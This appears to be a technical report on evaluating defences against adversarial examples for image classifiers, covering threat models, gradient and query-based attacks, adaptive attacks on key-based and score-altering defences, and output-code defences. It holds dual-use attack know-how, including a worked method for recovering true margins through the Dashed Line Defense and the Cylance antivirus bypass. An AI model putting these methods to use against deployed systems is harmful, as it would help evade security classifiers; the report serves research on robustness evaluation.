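# Evaluating defences against adversarial examples when the attacker knows the defence

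## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. The best-known examples are images. Pixel changes too small for a viewer to notice can, in the right pattern, make a neural network mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. Researchers first described the effect in neural networks in 2013 and have proposed many defences since, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that later work quickly overturns most papers that propose one.

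A recurring kind of defence trains the network to map each class to its own code, or to gather each class into its own tight cluster. These defences often withstand standard attacks (existing attacks run as published) but fail when the attacker targets the code or cluster directly. Explaining why starts with what a classifier computes.

### From input to label

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers $x$, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled between 0 and 1. The most common test dataset in this field is CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, with 3,072 numbers per photograph.

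Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2023), in *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding*, divide what happens next into two parts. The nonlinear layers turn the input into features $h(x)$, the output of the last hidden layer. A linear layer then turns the features into one score per class, $z(x) = W h(x) + b$. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities:

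$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label is the class with the largest $p_i$. With four classes and logits (2, 1, 0, −1), softmax gives roughly (0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03), so the network outputs the first class.

Training compares this output with a target, usually a one-hot vector $c$, which has a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_i c_i \log p_i$. With a one-hot target, this reduces to $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.44 if the first class is correct and 3.44 if the fourth is.

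*JMA* (2024) considers both one-hot targets and an alternative in which each class has a distinct codeword and training pushes the whole output vector towards the correct class's codeword. The label then depends on many outputs jointly, and designers have hoped that this makes the network harder to fool.

### The perturbation budget and the attacker's goal

Let $x$ be an image with correct label $y$. A changed image $x'$ is an adversarial example if the network gives it a label other than $y$ and the change is small:

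$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, L1 adds up the absolute changes, and L0 counts how many numbers changed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, fixed the budgets that most papers now use: 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

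The budget must be small enough that the attacker can't change an image's correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that an attacker with an L∞ budget above 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey, so no classifier could be robust at that budget.

The budget is one part of a threat model, which also includes the attacker's goal and knowledge. This report concerns the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights. Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within a norm bound, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited. They justify it by arguing that a network that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

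An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network outputs one particular wrong class $t$ that the attacker picked beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder, and their success is sometimes more informative. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that on ImageNet, turning a German shepherd into a Doberman may not mean much. For a defence, however, robustness to untargeted attacks is the stronger claim. An attacker can also target every wrong class in turn and keep any success. This multi-targeted attack takes more computation than a single untargeted run and often finds more adversarial examples.

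### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of inputs on which the classifier outputs the correct class for *every* perturbation within the budget. In practice, evaluators report the share of inputs still classified correctly under the attacks they ran.

The attack success rate looks at the same events from the attacker's side. Evaluators commonly count it only over images that the network labelled correctly before the attack, as Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, do. For an untargeted attack the two figures then convert into each other:

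$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

where clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. For a targeted attack they do not. An image that lands in the wrong wrong class is a failure for the attacker and still an error by the network.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports results for 98 CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard at the L∞ budget of 8/255. On average, their clean accuracy is 87.49% and their robust accuracy is 53.44%. The most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. By the formula above, the attack succeeded on about one in five of the images that this model had classified correctly. Undefended classifiers reach 99.5% clean accuracy on the same dataset.

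### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks search for an adversarial example by optimisation. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the loss $L$ small on a fixed image, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss large. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each number in the image, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.

The simplest attack of this sort, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient once and moves every number in the input by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. For an L∞ budget, it runs as follows.

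1. Start from a random point $x^0$ within the budget around the original image $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image $x^t$.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every number by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Wherever a number has left the permitted range, put it back at the edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, then perhaps start again from another random point.

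In one line:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

With a budget of 8, a pixel whose original brightness is 100 out of 255 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, steps of 2 move it to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection pulls back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. All the other pixels move at the same time. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the target class $t$ and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that class.

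Measured accuracy depends a good deal on the number of steps in the attack. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, a method known as adversarial training, and attacked it at a budget of 8 brightness levels. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On their network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, increasing the attack from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and twenty starts, at the same budget, lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%.

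Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture has shaped practice since, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still describes PGD with random restarts as the standard reference attack for L∞ robustness. But the evidence came from cross-entropy loss on networks they had trained with cross-entropy. The update formula works with any loss that has a usable gradient, and whether cross-entropy is the right loss to maximise remains an open question for networks trained with a different objective.

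### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the largest loss inside it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round and searched for the smallest change that succeeds. In its L2 form, their attack (C&W for short) looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second pushes the image into the target class $t$ by way of a margin between logits:

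$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

With $\kappa = 0$, the standard setting, $f$ is positive when any other class has a higher logit than the target, and zero otherwise. For the logits (2, 1, 0, −1) with the second class as target, $f$ is 2 − 1 = 1. A larger $\kappa$ requires the target's logit to exceed all the others by a margin.

The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too small, the image barely changes and the attack fails, while too large a value puts so much weight on reaching the target class that the image changes more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a binary search to find the smallest $c$ that still gave a success, with twenty rounds of up to 10,000 optimisation steps each. They wrote each pixel as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i)+1)$ and optimised over $w$, which kept every pixel between 0 and 1 without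 clipping.

The result for each image is a distance, the size of the smallest successful change. An evaluator can use these distances to compute robust accuracy at any budget by counting the correctly labelled images whose distance exceeds that budget.

The paper compares seven candidates for $f$. In one test on 1,000 MNIST instances with randomly chosen target classes, attacks using the margin between logits succeeded every time, while attacks using the same margin on softmax probabilities succeeded 44% of the time. Both formulas reach zero when the target class's score equals the highest score among the other classes, so both define success the same way. But the target's softmax probability hardly changes near the original image and then rises steeply, so the optimiser has little gradient to follow at the start.

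### Two uses of a norm

Norms appear in this subject in two different roles, and the phrase "L1 attack" can refer to either. Take the four numbers

$$v = (0.3,\; -0.1,\; 0,\; 0.2)$$

The L1 norm of $v$ is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.6. Its L2 norm is about 0.37 and its L∞ norm is 0.3.

Suppose first that $v$ is the change to an image of four pixels, from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7). Its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, is 0.6, so the attacker may make this change under an L1 budget of 0.6 but not under a budget of 0.5. Shirian and colleagues studied this L1-bounded attack. An L1 budget restricts only the total change: (0.6, 0, 0, 0) and (0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) both have an L1 norm of 0.6, though the first changes one pixel a lot and the second changes all four slightly. When Shirian and colleagues also capped the change to any single number in the image at 32/255 or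 less, L1 attacks on standard models kept a median of 97% of their success.

Now suppose that the network has four outputs, that the codeword of the correct class is (0, 1, 1, 0), and that the network outputs (0.3, 0.9, 1.0, 0.2). The output minus the codeword is again $v$, but its L1 norm of 0.6 now measures how far the output is from the correct codeword, not how much the image changed. An untargeted attacker tries to increase this distance, while a targeted attacker tries to decrease the distance to another class's codeword. In what follows, "L1-norm objective" always means the L1 distance between the network's output and a codeword, used as the quantity the attacker optimises.

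A single attack normally uses one norm in its objective and one to limit the change to the image, and the two often differ. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked one defence by minimising the squared L2 distance between the network's features and the vector assigned to a wrong class, while a separate budget of 0.031 limited the change to the image. Similarly, an attack with an L1-norm objective can run under an L∞ budget of 8/255.

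### Why a failed attack proves little

True robust accuracy depends on every perturbation within the budget, but an attack tries only some of them. Finding an adversarial example for an image proves that the model is not robust on that image, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. The robust accuracy measured with any attack is therefore only an upper bound on the true value.

Computing true robust accuracy is infeasible for networks of useful size; Croce and colleagues note that for norm budgets the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound by counting only the correctly classified inputs for which a mathematical proof shows that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. Accuracy under attack can never be lower than certified accuracy, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, and true robust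 accuracy lies between the two. The gap is often wide, especially for networks that were not trained with certification in mind.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that attack-based estimates of robustness err in one direction. Testing on more images shrinks the random error in ordinary test accuracy, but it does not stop a weak attack from overstating robustness.

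Testing with only one attack can greatly overstate a network's robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports results for a face-recognition network with a privacy defence called MID, tested with AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks that evaluators run without tuning. At a budget of 0.031, accuracy was 88.8% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, 16.9% under FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, and 0.9% under a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Under all four attacks together, accuracy was zero.

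Defensive distillation retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy. It cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's later attacks succeeded against it on 100% of images.

An upper bound can still be useful, since some are tight. The top entry on the RobustBench leaderboard in 2021 scored 66.58% under AutoAttack, and adding a multi-targeted attack lowered that only to 66.56%. But Croce and colleagues got such stable figures partly by choosing which models to admit. They excluded randomised classifiers, classifiers whose gradients are zero and classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each input, because such designs often stop standard attacks without removing the adversarial examples, a form of gradient masking. For a new kind of defence, nobody knows in advance how loose the bound is because, as Carlini and colleagues explain,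 existing attacks were tuned and tested only against existing defences. They therefore ask evaluators to build adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence after it has been fully specified.

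## What an informed attacker knows, and why to assume one

An adaptive attack needs an informed attacker, one who knows how the defence works, including its training objective and any class codes or centres. This attacker may or may not also have the weights, the training data or the random numbers that the defence uses. Athalye and colleagues noticed that papers used "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" to describe slightly different sets of knowledge, so they listed the separate things a defender might reveal or keep secret instead of redefining the terms. The table follows their list, but gives the defence objective and the codebook (the full set of codewords) separate rows because attacks on code-based defences depend on them.

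| What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Architecture and weights | Compute the network's exact output and gradients for any image |
| Training data | Train a substitute network and attack that |
| Defence objective | Optimise the quantity that the defence trained the network to minimise |
| Codebook or class centres | Push the output towards a chosen class's codeword or centre |
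| Random seeds or keys | Reproduce any random or secret step exactly |
| Query access | Send in images and learn from the scores or labels that come back |

An attacker can have some of these without the others, but can often work out one from another. Suppose a defender publishes the weights and hides the codebook. The attacker can run some training images of each class through the network and average the outputs for each class. If training worked, each average lies close to that class's codeword.

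When a defence uses randomness, an attacker may know the distribution without knowing the values drawn from it. For example, the attacker may know that the defence resizes each image by a random amount within a certain range, but not know the next amount. Athalye and colleagues grant the attacker the distribution but not the values. They also argue that any credible threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm, and query the network.

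### White-box is not the same as adaptive

An attacker can know every weight in a network and still use a standard attack that isn't adapted to the defence. PGD as published maximises cross-entropy, whatever loss the defender used in training. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with a fully differentiable denoising front end, which gives the attacker real gradients to follow. These networks kept about 80–90% accuracy under standard PGD even though they were fully breakable.

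One of the defences that Athalye and colleagues studied in 2018 resized each ImageNet photograph to a random size and padded it at random before classifying it. Its designers attacked it with full access to the network, using a small fixed set of resizing patterns, and measured 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew fresh patterns at every step and averaged the gradients, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Accuracy fell to 0.0% at an L∞ budget of 0.031. Both attacks used the same threat model, in which the attacker has the weights and knows the distribution of patterns, but only the second sampled from the whole distribution.

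An evaluation that attempts adaptive attacks can still miss ones that work. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences that had all been evaluated this way. Attackers can also adapt without access to the model's weights, as several attacks from 2026 show.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for assuming an informed attacker has four premises:

1. A claim of robustness is a claim about the worst attacker in the threat model.
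2. A standard attack is only one of the attackers in that threat model.
3. A defender can't count on the design staying secret.
4. Once attackers know the design, acting on the knowledge is cheap.

Robust accuracy is defined over every perturbation within the budget, so it almost follows that robustness concerns the worst attacker. Carlini and colleagues illustrate why random testing is no substitute for a deliberate attack. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one. The worst case matters even to researchers who have no particular attacker in mind and only want to know how badly a system can behave.

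A defender can still limit a robustness claim to a stated threat model. Carlini and colleagues accept that a spam filter whose attackers have no direct access to the model needs a different evaluation from the vision system of a self-driving car. They also hold that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the threat model its designers stated. But they see no justification for a threat model in which the attacker doesn't know that the defence exists. Withstanding such an attacker is the bare minimum and doesn't show whether the defence will withstand later attacks.

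Whether other attacks do better than a standard one is an empirical question. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as robust in the white-box setting. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Adversarial training held up, in that the attacks on the network of Mądry and colleagues succeeded on some images but the results were consistent with the accuracy its designers had claimed.

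In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle to defences against adversarial examples. They consider it unreasonable to expect an algorithm to stay secret, even when attackers have no access to the weights. If a defence has been published, attackers can read about its design in the paper.

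A commercial product is a better test. In 2019 researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber tried to reverse-engineer the model inside Cylance's antivirus software, which they chose because it was publicly available and well regarded. In their account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, they report finding a bias that allowed a universal bypass. Appending certain strings to a malicious file was enough to make the product classify it as harmless. CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, says the attack reportedly worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, while Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. CERT/CC judged that the attack took little effort in either case.

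One vendor's failure doesn't prove that every design leaks, but defenders still can't rely on secrecy, because a vendor has no good way of knowing whether somebody has already reverse-engineered its product. *The Defensive Stack Is Exposed*, a post by the security firm TrustedSec, calls hidden product logic "temporary friction", which seems about right.

The weakest premise is that adaptive attacks take little effort, though this is true of some. One of the ICLR defences switched off neurons at random, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step, fixed a numerical problem and brought its accuracy to 0%. But Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences they studied, and concluded that adaptive attacks need careful tuning by hand. Fu, Guo and Luo note in *Dashed Line Defense*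 (2026) that Yao and colleagues (2021) have since built a tool that automates crafting such attacks.

An attack also has to be designed only once. After someone publishes the code, the next attacker can use it without any insight of their own, though they still have to run it for every image. Athalye and colleagues argue that the time this takes shouldn't count as robustness, so a defence that takes ten seconds to break on each image is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is convincing when the computation runs on the attacker's own machines, but less so when the attack queries someone else's server, because the owner can count the queries and cut the attacker off. An evaluation should therefore report how much computation and how many queries the adaptive attack used.

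### The objection from real incidents

Many people who run machine-learning systems think that evaluating defences against informed attackers is irrelevant in practice. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue this from real incidents in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved computing gradients. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, its detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, so experts had to judge them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found evasion techniques that had been around for decades.

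They also point out that the classifier is usually only one part of the system. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each mixing machine learning with other methods. The outer layers block attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. The system's response draws on several layers and is delayed, so an attacker gets little feedback to optimise against. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that defences which work only against attackers with limited knowledge are also valuable, because such attackers are more common.

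Others have made similar arguments. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that defence papers mostly studied toy games unrelated to any specific security concern. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world attacks, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It assesses whether each attack would have served a real attacker's goals, whether measures outside machine learning would have stopped it, and whether it came from academics without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders have neither a network intrusion detector's gradients nor any intended way to query it.

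A company should take this evidence seriously when deciding how to spend its security budget. If decades-old tricks still get past its phishing detector, it can work on robustness to PGD later. But the evidence is limited, because victims may not recognise an attack that used gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

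More importantly, the objection is about gradients, which an informed attacker may not need. The Cylance bypass came from studying how the product worked, and using it only required appending text. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the same objection and models an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one, whereas a better-equipped attacker would use the gradient to choose. Even without gradients, an attacker can use knowledge of the defence to decide what to optimise.

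The objection also doesn't justify a reported white-box robustness figure, because white-box robustness assumes that the attacker has the weights. If the designers think that real attackers won't have them, they can claim robustness to attackers without the weights and test that.

### When a secret is part of the defence

Kerckhoffs's principle allows one secret, the key, and some defences use one. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposes a classifier with a secret block. The attacker knows the architecture, has the training and test data and can observe the output for any input, but doesn't have the key to the block. Other designs use a secret key to choose the codebook at random.

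These defences rely on a secret just as cryptography does, so they shouldn't be dismissed as security through obscurity. But Carlini and colleagues accept a secret as a key only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Their example of a secret that fails is a fixed random vector added to every output, which an attacker can recover by subtracting the output they expected from the output they observed. The defender may draw new random numbers for each input, provided that the attacker knows their distribution.

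The threat model also has to name the secret, so that other researchers can attack the rest of the defence. Nobody can test a paper's claim if the paper keeps its seed private without saying so.

### A private key under attack: LINAC

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, offer an unusually careful test of a key-based defence, partly because they attacked their own design as hard as they could and made no claim that it was robust. They call the defence LINAC, for Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding. It transforms each image before the classifier sees it:

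1. A secret 64-bit number, the private key, seeds a random number generator.
2. The generator sets the starting weights of a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs a colour. It also sets the order in which training visits the pixels.
3. LINAC trains this small network on the one image, for ten passes over its pixels, until it roughly reproduces the colours.
4. For each pixel, LINAC discards the output colour and keeps the activations of a middle layer. These activations, arranged in the shape of the image, are what the classifier receives.

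An attacker facing LINAC knows the algorithm, the training data and all the classifier's weights, but not the key. Without the key, they can't compute the classifier's output for an image of their choosing, which most attacks need to do. Attackers usually get around a transformation that is hard to differentiate by using what Athalye and colleagues call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). This method runs the real transformation forwards and substitutes a simple stand-in only when computing gradients, but a LINAC attacker can't run the transformation forwards without the key.

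Guessing the key doesn't work. A 64-bit key has about 18 billion billion possible values. Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 random keys and measured the classifier's accuracy on clean test images transformed with each. Accuracy averaged about 30% and reached 57% at best, compared with 93.08% for the correct key.

They therefore attacked in two other ways. One was to find adversarial examples for networks that the attacker could train, and hope that they would also fool the defended classifier. The other was an attack built for the purpose, which they call Parametric Bypass Approximation (PBA). The attacker freezes the defended classifier $f$ with its known weights $\hat\theta$, puts a new trainable network $h_\psi$ in front of it where LINAC would be, and trains only that new part:

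$$\psi^* = \arg\min_\psi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_{\hat\theta}(h_\psi(x)),\, y\big)\big]$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss and the average runs over the training data. The new part is trained only to give the classifier an input that leads to the right label, not to imitate LINAC. Together with the classifier, it forms a complete network with ordinary gradients. The attacker finds adversarial examples for this network and tries them on the real system.

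The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the percentage of images that a model still classified correctly under all four attack methods.

| Source of the adversarial examples | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An undefended network | 81.91 | 86.06 |
| Ten LINAC networks with keys chosen by the attacker | 75.64 | 83.48 |
| Ten networks with a simplified LINAC, using BPDA | 51.17 | 71.89 |
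| An adversarially trained network (L2) | 39.20 | 71.92 |
| All 23 networks that the attacker trained | 37.04 | 68.41 |
| PBA | 35.32 | 61.23 |

An evaluator who stopped after the first row would have reported that the defence worked remarkably well. The 23 networks together took about a hundred times the computation of a standard evaluation, and PBA did better with far less computation. Pooling all the rows would give figures no higher than those for PBA, and probably lower.

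The bypass network had 95.35% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD. The classifier behind LINAC therefore has no robustness of its own, and any robustness LINAC has comes from the attacker not knowing the key. Relying on a secret key is legitimate if the key is a good one. LINAC's key is named and hard to guess, but it is also hard to replace, because the classifier works poorly with any key other than the one it was trained with. If the key leaks, the defender has to train a new classifier.

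PBA also defeated an older defence, Block Pixel Shuffle, which scrambles the pixels within blocks according to a secret key. Block Pixel Shuffle had kept 69% accuracy in L2 against attacks that used other networks as sources. PBA bypassed the secret part and reduced accuracy to 0% in both norms, so the key had protected the defence only against attackers who had not yet thought of this approach.

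### Attackers who know the rule but not the weights

An attacker targeting a model behind a web service often has no access to the weights but can submit images and see the scores. The strongest attack of this kind in wide use is Square Attack. It changes a random square of the image, computes the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest other score, and keeps the change if the margin went down. The attack succeeds once the margin is negative.

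A family of defences interferes with this by altering the scores without changing the label. The best known is Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA, 2022). Its simplest version, AAA-linear, divides the range of possible margins into intervals and reverses the direction within each one. When the true margin falls, the margin the attacker sees rises, so the attacker discards changes that were working. An attacker who knows the rule keeps the changes that raise the visible margin instead. Fu and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network RegNet-Y had classified correctly, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries per image. Accuracy dropped from 79.9% to 17.5%.

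AAA-sine was the repair. Its formula for the visible margin simplifies to

$$D(m) = m + \alpha\tau \sin(2\pi m/\tau)$$

where $m$ is the true margin, and the default settings are $\tau = 6$ and $\alpha = 0.7$. The visible margin now rises in some places and falls in others. As the true margin shrinks from 4.3 to 1.7, for example, the visible one climbs from about 0.2 to 5.8. An attacker who only goes down gets stuck near 4.3, and one who only goes up gets stuck elsewhere.

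But an attacker can do both. Fu and colleagues changed Square Attack to lower the visible margin until it has made no progress for a set number of tries, then raise it until it gets stuck again, and so on. This reduced the accuracy of AAA-sine from 61.7% to 41.5%. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) published much the same idea in *Random Logit Scaling* in July, calling it the Pendulum attack. On CIFAR-10, adapting the attack to the defence in this way raised its success rate against AAA-sine from 45.80% to 81.42%, but also raised the average number of queries per success from 115 to 2,946, about 26 times as many.

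Fu and colleagues proposed a replacement, Dashed Line Defense (DLD). Within each interval of length $\tau$, let $r$ be the distance of the true margin from the interval's lower end. DLD shows the attacker one of two values, measured from the same lower end:

$$\text{high: } h\tau + (1-h)\,r \qquad\qquad \text{low: } h\tau - h\,r$$

The branch it shows depends on $r$ and alternates between very narrow bands. With their settings of $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, a true margin of 2.8 appears as 0.96. If the attacker improves it to 2.7, it appears as 3.69, and at 2.6 it appears as 1.02. Both improvements look like setbacks compared with the original 0.96. Reversing direction doesn't help the attacker, because on the high branch a larger visible margin means a larger true one.

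They tested four versions of Square Attack: the standard one, the one that reverses direction, one that accepts worse candidates with a fixed probability, and one that accepts them less and less often as the attack goes on (simulated annealing). These are the accuracies on RegNet-Y, in per cent:

| Attack | No defence | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.1 | 79.9 | 61.7 | 76.4 |
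| Reversing | 6.9 | 17.5 | 41.5 | 77.7 |
| Fixed exploration | 32.4 | 76.7 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Simulated annealing | 61.5 | 68.5 | 62.6 | 66.3 |

DLD's worst-case accuracy under adaptive attack is probably lower than the 66.3% that Fu and colleagues give. That figure came from simulated annealing, the most effective attack they found against DLD, but simulated annealing is a weak attack. It left an undefended network with 61.5% accuracy, while the standard attack reduced the same network to 3.1%.

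A better attack follows from the formulas. DLD's protection depends on the attacker not knowing whether a visible margin comes from the high branch or the low one. But within an interval, every value on the high branch is at least $h\tau$ and every value on the low branch is at most $h\tau$. An attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can therefore tell which branch a margin comes from and solve for $r$. With the settings above, $h\tau$ is 1.8, so 0.96 must be a low value, and $r = (1.8 - 0.96)/0.3 = 2.8$. Likewise, 3.69 must be a high value, and $r = (3.69 - 1.8)/0.7 = 2.7$. If the service returns scores with enough decimal places, the attacker recovers the true margin from every query and can run the standard attack as though DLD were not there. None of the four attacks in the table does this. The defender could try to keep $\tau$ and $h$ secret, but the paper prints recommended values for both,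 so an attacker could probably guess them.

Random Logit Scaling, the defence that Dashtbani and colleagues proposed alongside their attack, does draw fresh randomness for each query. It multiplies all the logits by a random factor, and the attacker knows the range of possible factors but not the one drawn. They tested the defence by averaging over repeated queries, as EOT does. Increasing the number of queries per step from one to ten raised Square Attack's success rate from 40.48% to 55.48% with factors between 0.5 and 10, but only from 36.34% to 42.53% with factors between 0.5 and 1,000.

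The attacker knows that the factor multiplies every logit equally, so they can cancel it instead of averaging it out as noise. If the logits are (4, 2, 0) and the factor is 3, the attacker sees (12, 6, 0). In both cases, the gap between the first two classes is half the gap between the first and the third. An attacker who minimises this ratio needs one query for every ten that averaging needs, and the ratio still reaches zero exactly where the label changes. This would be the natural next attack to run before trusting the figures above.

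*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) presented a defence that is harder to undo. For each query, Gradient Confusion uses the network's gradients to work out which direction would help the attacker. It then slightly alters the probabilities it returns so that a different direction looks promising, while keeping the label the same and limiting the total change. An outsider can't reverse this by algebra, because the alteration depends on gradients that can only be computed with the network's weights, which only the owner has.

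Javeri and colleagues compared Gradient Confusion with AAA-sine and Random Logit Scaling on ImageNet, using the ViT-B/16 image classifier. They ran two adaptive attacks, EOT and Pendulum, with at most 1,000 queries per image, and reported the more successful attack for each defence. The attack success rate was 40.53% against AAA-sine, 36.19% against Random Logit Scaling and 30.12% against Gradient Confusion.

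Neither attack was designed for Gradient Confusion, though, and an attack designed for one defence is only a standard attack when an evaluator runs it on another. EOT averages out randomness, which Gradient Confusion doesn't have, and Pendulum exploits the wave in AAA-sine, a different defence. Square Attack, with no adaptation, succeeded on 33.83% of images against Gradient Confusion on the same network, more than either of the supposedly adaptive attacks did.

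An attacker who knows only that these defences don't change the label can also get around all of them with an attack that uses labels alone and ignores the scores. According to Dashtbani and colleagues, such attacks tend to need thousands of queries where attacks on scores need dozens, so a limit on queries may stop them. Altering the scores won't, as Dashtbani's group and Fu's group both acknowledge about their own defences.

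## Defences that give each class a code

Code-based defences change what the network learns to output, unlike score-altering defences, which change only what an attacker sees. Each class gets a codeword, and the network must reproduce the whole codeword. The method is much older than the discovery of adversarial examples, and the people who made it popular wanted to reduce ordinary mistakes.

### Error-correcting output codes

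*Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Dietterich and Bakiri, 1995) treats classification as a communication problem. The correct class is a message, and the limited training data and the flaws of the learning algorithm act as a noisy channel that corrupts it. Engineers protect messages from noise by adding redundant bits, so Dietterich and Bakiri gave each class a codeword with redundant bits. For handwritten digits, they used a 15-bit codeword for each of the ten classes and trained one binary classifier per bit. The first classifier separates even digits from odd ones, and the second separates 0, 4, 5, 8 and 9 from the rest. For a new image, the classifiers produce 15 bits, and the label is the class whose codeword is nearest to those bits.

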